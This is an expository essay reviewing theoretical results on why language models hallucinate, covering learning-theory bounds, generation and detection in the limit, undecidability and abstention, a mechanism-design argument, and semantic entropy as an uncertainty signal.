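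The family's important property is its flexibility, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false occurs in some candidate set. For statements of the form "this bridge can carry a truck weighing w tons", where only the bridge's weight limit is unknown, the VC dimension is 1. Any one such statement could be true or false, but for two different weights, the bridge can't carry the heavier truck and fail under the lighter one. For statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, the VC dimension is 1,000, because any combination of those people might have been born on 1 January.

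If the VC dimension is finite, a learner that can return any model can keep its hallucination rate below any chosen level ε and still be as informative as the source. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough training statements. The number it needs grows no faster than

(VC dimension × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The learner doesn't need any labeled falsehoods. It first discards every candidate set that conflicts with the training text. It then picks the most informative model that would have a low error rate under all the remaining candidates. Suppose the text reports that the bridge carried trucks of 3, 7 and 12 tons. The remaining candidates are all the weight limits of 12 tons or more. The learner can safely say that the bridge can carry trucks of 5 or 9.4 tons, since this is true under every remaining candidate, but it must avoid saying so of a 15-ton truck, which would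 exceed some of the remaining limits.

The first step never rules out the true set of facts, so the chosen model has a low error rate in the real world too. With enough text, the source also passes the safety test, so the most informative model that passes must be at least as informative as the source.

In the bridge example, nearly everything the model produces can be new, and all of it can be true. This doesn't contradict Das and Srivastava, because the facts are not regular. The training text makes the statement about 9.4 tons certain, but not the one about 15 tons.

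Birthdays have a finite VC dimension too, but the theorem is of little use for them. It requires so much training text that the text would already mention almost everyone the source is likely to mention. Wu and colleagues also prove that some families need about this much text. Their example is essentially a set of arbitrary facts. A random half of the statements are true, and a learner that has seen only a few of them is at least as likely to be wrong as right about a new one.

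However, a learner can keep producing new true statements despite a high VC dimension if every candidate set contains the same large body of truths. For example, a model could meet the information requirement by stating new sums forever, but those sums wouldn't help a user who asks for someone's birthday.

Knowledge of the facts does not always help a learner restricted to a class of models. Wu and colleagues give an example with two candidate sets of 100 statements that have one statement in common. The training text repeats only that statement, and each available model produces all the statements of one set equally often. The learner can choose the wrong model at least half the time, and 99% of that model's output is then false. An unrestricted learner would just repeat the shared statement. So besides knowledge of the facts, the learner needs a model that can limit its output to what the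 evidence supports.

The learning procedure is computationally inefficient, and Wu and colleagues describe their results as primarily conceptual. Another practical difficulty is that the learner's assumption about the facts must be correct. If the bridge sways dangerously under trucks of 9 to 10 tons, the new statement about 9.4 tons is false, and the learner cannot detect this from a text that mentions only 3, 7 and 12 tons.

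### Birthdays, sums and informed guesses

How much of this applies to real models depends on whether a learner can tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. It can do so for arithmetic but not for a stranger's birthday, even though a smaller share of the possible answers is correct in arithmetic.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem excludes facts that follow a rule, such as the sums of three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 pairs of these numbers and 1,799 possible totals, so only one in 1,799 statements that give a pair and a total is true. If we applied the bound to these statements with δ = 0.05, it would imply that at least 98.9% of a model's new sums are false, even though a pocket calculator gets them all right.

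Some evidence suggests that language models treat the two kinds of fact differently. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. When they searched the 500 most influential documents for each factual question, they found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. They almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions, which were chosen to be simple enough for the models to answer reliably. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, and the influential documents often demonstrated a method.

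But models also extend patterns that don't hold. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models on facts about fictitious people. Some lived in Paris and spoke French, and the models correctly inferred that another Paris resident spoke French. When the examples instead paired living in France with programming in Java, the models tended to infer that another resident of France programmed in Java. Four examples of a pairing could be enough for a model to extend it. Models learned the real pairings better, probably because they matched what the models had learned in pretraining. One model ranked deliberately wrong pairings of cities and languages no better than chance.

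I wouldn't call the Java inference unreasonable, because every example the models had seen supported it. The training examples alone don't show which patterns extend to new people. A learner needs some prior reason to expect that languages are linked to cities and that programming languages aren't linked to countries, and that expectation has to be right.

Many facts are more predictable than birthdays but less predictable than sums. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch every day, whose next lunch is easy to predict. A relaxed version of the bound allows an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and replaces K with rK. In the example with a million unseen statements, the minimum hallucination rate falls from 0.294 to 0.24 when r is 10, and to zero when r is 50. But even when r is 50, no unseen statement has more than a 5% chance of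 being true, so on average at least 95% of the model's new statements are still false although the bound is zero.

Uzunoglu and colleagues give a way to estimate how much clues can help. Suppose 30% of a model's output is new, 80% of that comes from their "frontier" of plausible candidates, and half of the frontier statements it produces are true. Then 12% of the model's output is discoveries and about 18% is errors. That error rate is much better than 29.4%, but still too high for a system that is supposed to present only facts. It falls if the model can pick out candidates that are 99% likely to be true, or if something checks the candidates before the model presents them.

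Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination without ending innovation. Mathematics is a favorable case because it has strong rules and reliable feedback, including machine-checked proofs. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. This was a new statement that mathematicians could check by calculation. A stranger's birthday can't be calculated, so feedback on it requires a record or a person who knows the date.

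Whether or not facts are regular, the share of a model's new statements that are true can't, on average, exceed the probability of the likeliest unseen statement, given all the information the model has. For 99% of its new statements to be true on average, some unseen statements must be at least 99% likely given that information. The model therefore needs either prior structure that matches the facts, so that the training text supports conclusions about facts it doesn't contain, or outside feedback about the facts.

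## False examples: what true text alone cannot teach

Negative examples, statements supplied in training with the label "false", are one form of outside feedback. Pretraining text contains none. Since the 1960s, some learning theorists have studied what a learner can do with only true statements and unlimited time, and what negative examples add.

### A game with one missing number

Mark Gold formulated the problem in 1967 as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows a list of candidate sets of statements, and the adversary secretly chooses one of them as the set of true statements. The adversary then reveals the true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each statement, the learner guesses which set the adversary chose, but isn't told whether the guess was right. The learner succeeds "in the limit" if it makes only finitely many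 mistakes, even if it doesn't know when it has made the last one.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an example. Each statement is a positive whole number, and the set of true statements is either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one.

Gold asked whether a learner can identify the adversary's set, and in this example it can't. The adversary starts by listing 2, 3, 4 and so on, holding back 1. If this continued forever, the true set would be "all except 1", so a successful learner must guess that set at some point. When it does, the adversary reveals 1 and holds back the next unlisted number until the learner guesses that this one is missing. By repeating this forever, the adversary reveals every number. The true set is therefore "all the numbers", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

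In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of candidate sets a learner can identify. Each candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. "All the numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite group leaves out some number, and the candidate that lacks only that number still contains the whole group. Most collections that interest theorists also fail the condition, including the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognize.

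### Producing new truths is easier

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed the task so that the learner only has to name a true statement the adversary hasn't revealed yet, rather than identify the true set.

In the example, the learner can always name the number that is one more than the largest it has seen. If 7 is missing, the learner makes a mistake while the largest number it has seen is 6. Once a number above 7 has appeared, the learner never errs again.

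Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can succeed at this task for every countable collection, meaning one whose candidates can be put in a numbered list. At step t, their method takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a statement the adversary has revealed. It then keeps each remaining candidate that is contained in every remaining candidate before it on the list. These sets are nested, and the learner names a new statement from the innermost one.

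This works because the true set is somewhere on the list, and the revealed statements eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. The true set then joins the nested sequence and stays there. From then on, the innermost set is either the true set or a subset of it, so everything the learner names is true.

The theorem gives no limit on how long the errors can continue. After any number of examples, whichever new number the learner names could be the missing one. If the missing number is m, naming one more than the largest example is safe after m different examples. But the learner doesn't know m, which could be a billion.

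### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the truth

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, adapt the game to the question of whether a model can produce falsehoods. A detector sees the adversary's true statements and, for any statement, can look up whether the model can produce it. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer.

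Suppose a generator can produce every whole number, and the true set contains either all of them or all but one. The generator never errs in the first case and errs on exactly one number in the second. The adversary can defeat any detector by holding back 1 until the detector reports an error, which it must eventually do because 1 might be missing from the true set. The adversary then reveals 1, holds back the next number not yet shown, and waits for another report. Every number eventually appears, so the generator never errs, but the detector has wrongly reported an error infinitely often. Producing new true numbers is still easy in this example.

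Karbasi and colleagues prove that, in general, a detector can succeed on a countable collection exactly when a learner can identify the true set. One direction is straightforward, because a detector can compare the generator's possible outputs with the learner's current guess, checking more statements at each step.

Conversely, suppose a detector works. A learner can test each candidate set as if it were a generator's output. True examples eventually eliminate any candidate that lacks a truth, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains a falsehood. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is then the true set.

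Negative examples make detection possible. Suppose the adversary must list every number, true or false, with a correct label. The detector can answer "no errors" until it receives a number labeled false that the generator can produce, and "errors" from then on. If 7 is such a number, its label appears after finitely many steps, and the detector is right from that point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this procedure works for every countable collection.

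The detector's answer is conclusive only when it reports errors, because it has then found a statement known to be false. If it reports no errors, it may not have seen the relevant label yet.

### Validity against breadth

A learner that only has to avoid falsehoods can stay within a tiny part of the truth. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that names only powers of 10 when every number counts as true. Its English example is a program that writes "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on forever.

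Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, also require breadth, meaning that the generator must be able to produce every true statement it hasn't seen. They prove that if a learner can't identify the set of true statements from true examples, no generator in a large class can eventually have full breadth and make no errors. The class includes any system that writes one token at a time, even if it can call other programs. Their *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the result to all generators.

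In the number example, a generator with full breadth and no errors could produce every unseen true number and no others. Its range would therefore show whether a number is missing, which no learner can determine from true examples.

The learner can still achieve near-complete breadth here by allowing every unseen number except the smallest. If 7 is missing, the learner excludes only 7 once 1 to 6 have appeared. If nothing is missing, it always excludes one true number, but that number changes as the adversary reveals more.

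This trick doesn't extend to many richer collections. Kalavasis and colleagues show that for the regular languages, no learner can always come within finitely many statements of full breadth without errors. They also show that the trick fails in the number example if the generator's range must eventually stop changing. A learner given labeled falsehoods as well as truths can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable collection.

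Breadth can also be measured by degree. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put all possible statements in a fixed order and measure the fraction of true ones the learner produces, looking further and further down the order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can score zero on this measure because it may keep narrowing to smaller sets. Kleinberg and Wei designed a method that always scores at least one-eighth and still eventually stops making errors. They raised the guaranteed score to one-half in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025).

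No deterministic learner can guarantee credit for more than half of the true statements, even if it knows which statements are true. The measure counts only statements that the learner produces before the adversary reveals them, and the adversary can take half by always revealing the earliest true statement that neither side has used. Cai and colleagues show that a learner that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of its statements in advance.

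The trade-off is therefore severe for a system that must be able to state every truth, but much milder for one that can leave out half of them. The omitted half may still include the truths a particular user needs.

### When some errors are allowed

The results so far require errors to stop completely. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) allow errors to continue forever as long as their share of the output falls toward zero. For example, a learner may err at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

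Occasional guessing helps when the adversary reveals only a small share of the true statements. If only a tenth of them ever appear, a learner that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee covering just 5% of all true statements. Strauss and colleagues' method raises that to 90% by mixing exploratory guesses into otherwise safe output. The guesses can be extremely rare because the learner has unlimited time to work through them, so the method offers little to a user who needs an answer soon.

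Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, ask how low the long-run error rate can go. They prove a strict hierarchy in which, for every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection on which some learner can keep its errors to that rate but none can guarantee a lower one. On other collections the rate can fall to zero, but the errors never stop completely. On one collection, the adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a new truth.

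Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection in which a learner can eventually avoid all errors, but no learner is guaranteed to cover more than a vanishing fraction of the truth, however often it is allowed to err.

The hierarchy applies only to uncountable collections, which are too large to arrange in a numbered list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method makes only finitely many errors on countable collections. The hierarchy can still matter in practice because arbitrary facts can produce an uncountable collection.

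If there were an endless supply of people, each of whom could have been born on any day of the year, an adversary could make the learner wrong about everyone new. Whenever the learner names a date for someone, the adversary can reveal that the person was born on a different day. It can use occasional turns to reveal the birthdays of people the learner hasn't mentioned. The real population is finite, but the learner is in the same position as long as there are people whose birthdays it hasn't seen.

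### What carries over to real models

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that their result on breadth also holds for examples drawn at random from a fixed source. The result therefore does not depend on an adversary arranging the training text, which does not happen with real models. The difficulty comes from the range of possible truths that the learner must allow for.

If that range is narrow enough, true examples can be sufficient. Suppose a bridge has an unknown weight limit in whole tons, and every load it can carry eventually appears in the text. The heaviest load seen so far will eventually equal the limit. A detector that flags any generator claiming the bridge can carry more than that load will therefore eventually be right, without any labeled falsehoods.

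This stops working if the learner must also consider that the bridge might have no limit, because the detector would keep flagging a correct generator. Gold's original theorem concerned a similar case. He proved that no learner can identify a collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set, as Alves (2021) explains in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*.

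With background knowledge, a learner can also get negative examples from true statements, without any labels. Since a person has only one birthday, a correct date rules out the other 364. If a railway timetable is complete, a train it omits doesn't run. In the number game, an adversary who had to reveal the true numbers in increasing order would show that 7 isn't one of them by going straight from 6 to 8.

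Most of these theorems also leave out prompts. A learner that can choose what to say can avoid the missing number by naming a larger one, but a chatbot has to answer the question it gets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts. They first require every prompt to have arbitrarily long valid completions in every candidate set. They then require only at least one new valid completion, but assume the learner can answer some additional questions about the candidate sets. Both versions guarantee only that errors eventually stop.

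Prompts do remove the guarantee that, with finitely many candidates, a fixed number of examples is enough for error-free generation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this can fail with just two candidates. Both contain every string that starts with "a", but one contains the odd-length strings that start with "b" and the other the even-length ones. The adversary can reveal any number of strings that start with "a" and then ask for one that starts with "b", and the learner can't tell whether its length should be odd or even. A model has the same problem if its training text covers one subject thoroughly and a user asks about another.

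The lack of a time limit also weakens the positive result on detection. That result requires every possible statement to receive a label eventually, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in practice. Checking an error rate is much easier than establishing that a generator never errs. If a model errs on at least 1% of its outputs, the chance that 300 random outputs are all correct is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and people can label that many. This check would almost certainly miss the generator whose only error is the number 7, but a user would hardly ever encounter that error.

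The detection procedure above also requires correct labels. If one person wrongly labels a true number as false, the detector permanently flags a faultless generator. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection remains possible when some negative labels are wrong. A practical detector would at least need to weigh repeated or independent labels instead of treating each one as correct.

### Evidence from labeled errors

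Karbasi and colleagues argue that their theorem helps explain why developers rely on human feedback in post-training. The theorem supports this explanation only loosely, since people can rate only a tiny fraction of what a model might say. Post-training feedback can also reduce errors in ways the theorem doesn't cover, such as rewarding abstention.

The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, mostly concern error detection. Azaria and Mitchell used sentences labeled correct or incorrect to train a classifier on a model's internal states. It did much better than methods based on output probability. Niu and colleagues improved detection by training language models on carefully labeled examples of hallucination. Kamoi and colleagues found that language models were poor at detecting errors in other models' responses.

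These results fit the theory, but they measure how well a system recognizes errors, not how often a model makes them. They also don't isolate the effect of negative examples, because the labeled sets contain correct statements too. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on statements labeled true and another on the same number of statements, some of them labeled false. Comparing their error rates when both answer the same share of questions would show whether the false examples reduce fabrication or only make the model answer less often.

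### When information about falsehoods is necessary

In the number game, true statements alone cannot rule out a candidate set that contains every truth and also a falsehood, because no true statement conflicts with it. To rule it out, the learner needs to find out that something in the set is false.

If true examples alone don't identify the facts in some field, a system needs information about what is false to eventually be able to state every truth in that field and no falsehoods. A detector also needs such information to eventually determine whether the system ever errs. It can come from labeled errors, a rule such as one birthday per person, or a record known to be complete.

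## Abstaining and answering: the limits on any computable system

A learner that lacks a fact, or a label for a falsehood, can in principle get it. But Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that every language model must hallucinate, however much data it has, simply because it is a computer program. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on what counts as a hallucination and on whether the model may decline to answer.

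### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a function that takes any text and returns another text after finitely many steps. They assume every question has exactly one correct answer and say a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different one.

Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They put the models in rows and the questions in columns, and fill in every model's answers. They then choose the correct answers by changing each entry on the diagonal, shown here in bold.

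| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The method also works for an infinite list of models. The list can include every model at every stage of its training, so further training doesn't help.

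A variant gives each model infinitely many errors. Since an answer can be any text, there is always one that differs from all of the first *k* models' answers to question *k*. If that is the correct answer for each question, model A is wrong on every question, model B on every question from the second onward, and so on.

The proof chooses its correct answers to contradict the listed models, regardless of any facts about the world. A program could produce all of these answers by running the listed models and changing their outputs, so a system that never errs exists but isn't on the list. To cover every computable model, Xu and colleagues apply the argument to one model at a time, with different correct answers for each. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, by Suzuki and colleagues, proves the stronger result that there is a single assignment of acceptable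 answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often.

The argument assumes that the model must always answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the designated answer. It also assumes that any departure from the designated answer is a hallucination. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the answer to whether a shark is a fish or a mammal is "Fish.", so a model that replied "A shark is a fish" would be hallucinating. Suzuki and colleagues relax the second assumption by allowing several acceptable answers to each question. But their theorem still requires "I don't know" to be unacceptable for infinitely many questions, because otherwise a model that always gave this reply would be a counterexample.

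Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue more broadly, in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, that every stage of a model's operation, from collecting training data to checking facts, has some chance of producing a hallucination. For fact-checking, they count even a one-character difference from an ideal model's output as a hallucination.

Banerjee and colleagues base much of their case on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. Banerjee and colleagues infer that a model cannot determine in advance how long its output will be, and so cannot rule out any output, including a false one. This inference fails for chatbots that stop after a fixed number of tokens, since anyone can find the output's length by running the model. The argument also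 doesn't show that errors have a nonzero probability. Undecidability means that no single procedure is right in every case, but it doesn't determine how often a given procedure is wrong.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onward makes infinitely many errors, but a user will encounter one only about once in a million questions.

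Suzuki and colleagues prove that, given enough training data, some training method brings the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and whatever users tend to ask. They assume that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the training questions come from the same source as the users' questions. To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

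The program in their proof memorizes the training answers and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. Long questions are rare, and with enough data nearly all the short ones will have appeared. But the amount of data required is impractical, since there are more than 4 × 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can succeed with much less data in the worst case, because without assumptions about the facts, the answer to one question can't be inferred from the answer to another.

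Suzuki and colleagues offer this as a rebuttal, not as a way to build a model. The rebuttal succeeds because it shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate. It does not remove the statistical lower bound for rare facts, which applies when the training text omits many of the answers. Whether a tiny error probability is acceptable also depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues point to data compression, where engineers have long accepted methods that fail on a very large number of very unlikely messages.

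### What abstention leaves unsolved

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Their argument rejects the premise that a model must always answer.

Requiring a model to answer every question matters even when the correct answers aren't rigged against it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether any given program halts. If the model were wrong about only finitely many programs, we could put the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. It could avoid every error if it were allowed to abstain.

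A system that abstains on everything makes no errors but is useless, so the question is how much an error-free system can answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, partially answers this using two definitions. A system is sound if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct. It covers a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to each of them.

Imamura's example is a formal theory, which is a list of axioms with rules for deriving sentences from them. A sentence is provable if it can be derived from the axioms, and refutable if its negation can be. If the theory is consistent, no sentence is both. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some sentences are neither provable nor refutable in a consistent theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

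Suppose we ask a system, for each sentence, whether the theory proves it. The system must say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, but it may abstain on sentences that are neither. No computable system that always finishes can do this, even though every sentence it must answer has a proof or a disproof.

To prove this, Imamura collects all the sentences for which the system outputs "yes". The collection contains every provable sentence and no refutable one, so it separates the two sets. If the system is computable, so is the collection, because we can test membership by running the system. But logicians have known since the 1950s that no computable collection separates these two sets (a property called computable inseparability), so no such computable system can exist.

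A self-referential sentence shows why the sets are inseparable. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence R about whole numbers that amounts to "the system does not answer 'yes' to R". If the system answers "yes" to R, the theory can prove that it did by working through the finite computation step by step. This refutes R, so the system should have answered "no". If the system answers "no" or abstains, the theory can prove that in the same way, which proves R, so the system should have answered "yes".

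This is the diagonal argument again, but here the theory fixes the correct answers before anyone builds a system. Adding R to a table of exceptions doesn't help, since the amended system has its own R. A sound system must abstain on infinitely many sentences that the theory settles, because if it abstained on only finitely many, a table could supply the missing answers.

Calling other programs doesn't help either, since the system and its tools together still amount to one program, though Xu and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge might avoid the limit in their own theorem. Imamura's result also holds for a system that can consult a perfect solver for the halting problem. Such a system could cover the provable and refutable sentences, but it could not cover a certain harder pair of sets.

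Suzuki and colleagues note that the right reply to "Is the continuum hypothesis true?" may be that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. This reply is a claim about the axioms and can be wrong, so it isn't an abstention. A sound system can abstain on any sentence by answering "I don't know", which makes no claim about the axioms.

### Time limits and decidable theories

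Imamura's impossibility result for this theory depends on the requirement that the system always finish. Without that requirement, a system can search through the theory's proofs one by one and answer when it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. This procedure is never wrong and eventually answers every sentence that the theory settles. It runs forever on the others. If we stop the search after an hour and output "I don't know", the procedure always finishes, but it abstains on every sentence whose proof takes longer to find.

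*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trade-off in much simpler problems. In one example, a patient can receive two chemotherapy treatments that deliver the drug at different rates, and the task is to reach a fixed total dose in the shortest time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, which is trivial to identify when the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second.

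But a question can also specify a rate with a program that calculates it to any desired precision, and different programs can calculate the same rate, just as 0.999… and 1 are the same number. A system can run two such programs at increasing precision until the results show that the rates differ. If the rates are equal, this never happens, and the system has no general way to find out that they are equal.

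Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system that always answers, and accepts every such wording of these problems, must be wrong infinitely often, though a more limited system can get every problem right if it receives each one in a single fixed wording. They also prove that a system with a time limit can avoid errors by saying "I don't know" when time runs out. With a long enough limit, it will solve any given problem that has only one solution. When the rates are equal, the problem has more than one solution because any division between the treatments is correct, but the system always says "I don't know".

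This doesn't show that today's abstention methods are adequate. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that practical methods, such as declining to answer when a model's confidence is below a threshold, compute what their theorem requires.

In some theories, a system doesn't need to abstain. Presburger arithmetic describes whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. It can express statements such as "every number is either even or odd", and an algorithm can determine whether each of its sentences is true. A system that runs this algorithm is sound and answers every question in the theory. Presburger arithmetic is too weak to describe arbitrary computations, so we can't write the sentence R in it.

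Xu and colleagues note that the number of steps needed to decide a sentence of Presburger arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially with the sentence's length. An error-free system that must reply within a practical time limit would therefore have to abstain on some sentences, even though an algorithm exists that can decide them.

Xu and colleagues tried to confirm such limits by asking three models to list every string of a given length made from the letters *a* and *b*. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly cannot complete the list once the strings are long enough. The best of the three, GPT-4, succeeded up to length six and failed at seven. But a short program can instantly print all 128 strings of length seven, which total 896 characters, so GPT-4's failure was an ordinary mistake and poor evidence for a limit on computation.

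### Do a model's components bid against each other?

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the conflict inside the model. The opening example is a question about how trade negotiations between two countries, A and B, ended in February 2025. The model has information that the countries held talks and that A wanted a trade agreement, but it has no information about the outcome.

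Karpowicz considers four replies about the outcome of trade talks. The model could answer that it has no information about the outcome, which leaves out the information it has about the talks. It could answer that it isn't certain of anything about the talks, which denies having information it has. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%. Or it could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the result.

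The last reply is truthful and uses all the information the model has. Karpowicz objects only that it may irritate a user who wants a decisive answer. That is a problem if developers train models to please users, but it doesn't make a good truthful reply impossible.

The theorem itself treats the model's components as bidders in an auction. These might be attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Each component has private knowledge and prefers outputs that fit it. The theorem concerns four properties:

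| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Reporting its knowledge honestly is each component's best strategy, whatever the others do |
| Conservation of information | The charges and credits that components receive for influencing the output add up to zero |
| Participation, or revelation of knowledge | No component with relevant knowledge loses by contributing |
| Optimality | The output is the best one that the combined knowledge supports |

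The conflict comes from economics. Suppose two neighbors are considering a shared lamp that costs $10 and is worth $8 to each of them. To get honest valuations, we can charge each neighbor the cost minus the other's reported value, which is $2. Neither can reduce her payment by lying, and they correctly decide to buy the lamp. But together they pay only $4 of the $10. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that, under fairly general conditions, payments that secure both honesty and the best decision can't always add up to exactly the cost.

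Karpowicz proves that the four properties conflict in the same way when the components' knowledge is "contested", which typically means that they all share a relevant fact. If each component holds separate facts, the conflict can be avoided.

The paper concedes that its proof never uses participation. It also concedes that the conflict disappears if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, or if a single reply can express all the relevant truth that the model can derive. The fourth reply about the trade talks seems to express all of it.

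Treating components as bidders is also hard to justify. Bidders need an incentive to be honest because each can gain at the others' expense. Karpowicz equates a component's payoff with its contribution to reducing the training loss, but training adjusts all the components together to reduce one shared loss. An attention head has no interests and no choice about what to report, since its weights and input determine its output. Karpowicz argues that the developers are the real players and the components carry out their strategies, but developers who share a goal don't need to pay each other to be honest. Karpowicz also acknowledges that the assumption of independent knowledge is usually too strong for neural networks, and leaves experimental tests to later work.

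Even if the analogy held, an unbalanced account would not make a statement false. A second version of the theorem, which replaces bids with probabilities, shows this. Suppose one component gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, another gives it 50%, and the model averages them to 70%. With a logarithmic penalty, the components' penalties average 0.40, but the penalty for the combined forecast is 0.36. Karpowicz counts the difference as confidence that the components did not supply. Yet the word is correct, and the difference arises because the model averages the two forecasts and the logarithm is curved.

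In a third version, for transformers, the size of the gap depends on how the analyst divides the network into components, even though the output stays the same. Karpowicz accepts that the gap can't show whether an answer lacks support. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a condition that truthful systems must meet.

### When an error-free system must abstain

Imamura's theorem establishes that the ability to abstain is necessary for avoiding all errors in some undecidable domains. A computable system that always finishes and is never wrong about what a theory of arithmetic proves must sometimes abstain, even on sentences that the theory settles. The same is true of such a system when it answers questions about whether programs halt.

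As Imamura states, the theorem doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. For any finite list of questions with known answers, some program gets them all right by storing the answers, so undecidability can't explain why a model gets a birthday wrong.

It also can't explain the errors on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because a stored table could answer every question on the test. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had the 26% error rate mentioned earlier, abstained far more often and got almost as many right, 22% against 24%. The models gave wrong answers because they lacked the facts or couldn't recall them, and did not abstain.

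## An internal signal that separates known from unknown

Abstaining lowers a model's error rate only if whatever triggers abstention differs, on average, between the questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right. If it abstains on 50 of the 100 at random, it gives about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 40% of its answers are still wrong.

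The claim that a truthful system needs an internal signal of what it knows depends on three premises: the system must answer a useful share of questions, some of the answers it could give must be wrong, and whatever determines when it answers must come from the model itself, not from a document, a database or a second model. "Knows" here means only that the model would answer correctly.

A model may have an internal signal that is too inaccurate to use, or an accurate one that doesn't affect what it writes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, refused 147 of 784 questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind name a year. The model never refused obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

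### Agreement among repeated answers

One way to look for a signal is to ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and see whether its answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure called *semantic entropy*. It measures the spread of a model's answers over meanings, so differences in wording don't affect it.

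*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates it with the capital of Canada, which is Ottawa. Suppose that out of ten samples, five mean Toronto (some read "Toronto" and others "The answer is Toronto"), three mean Ottawa and two mean Montreal. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the simple counting formula in *HalluScan* (2026), the semantic entropy is

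−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Five Toronto, three Ottawa, two Montreal | 1.03 |
| Ten Ottawa, all worded differently | 0 |
| Ten Toronto, all worded differently | 0 |

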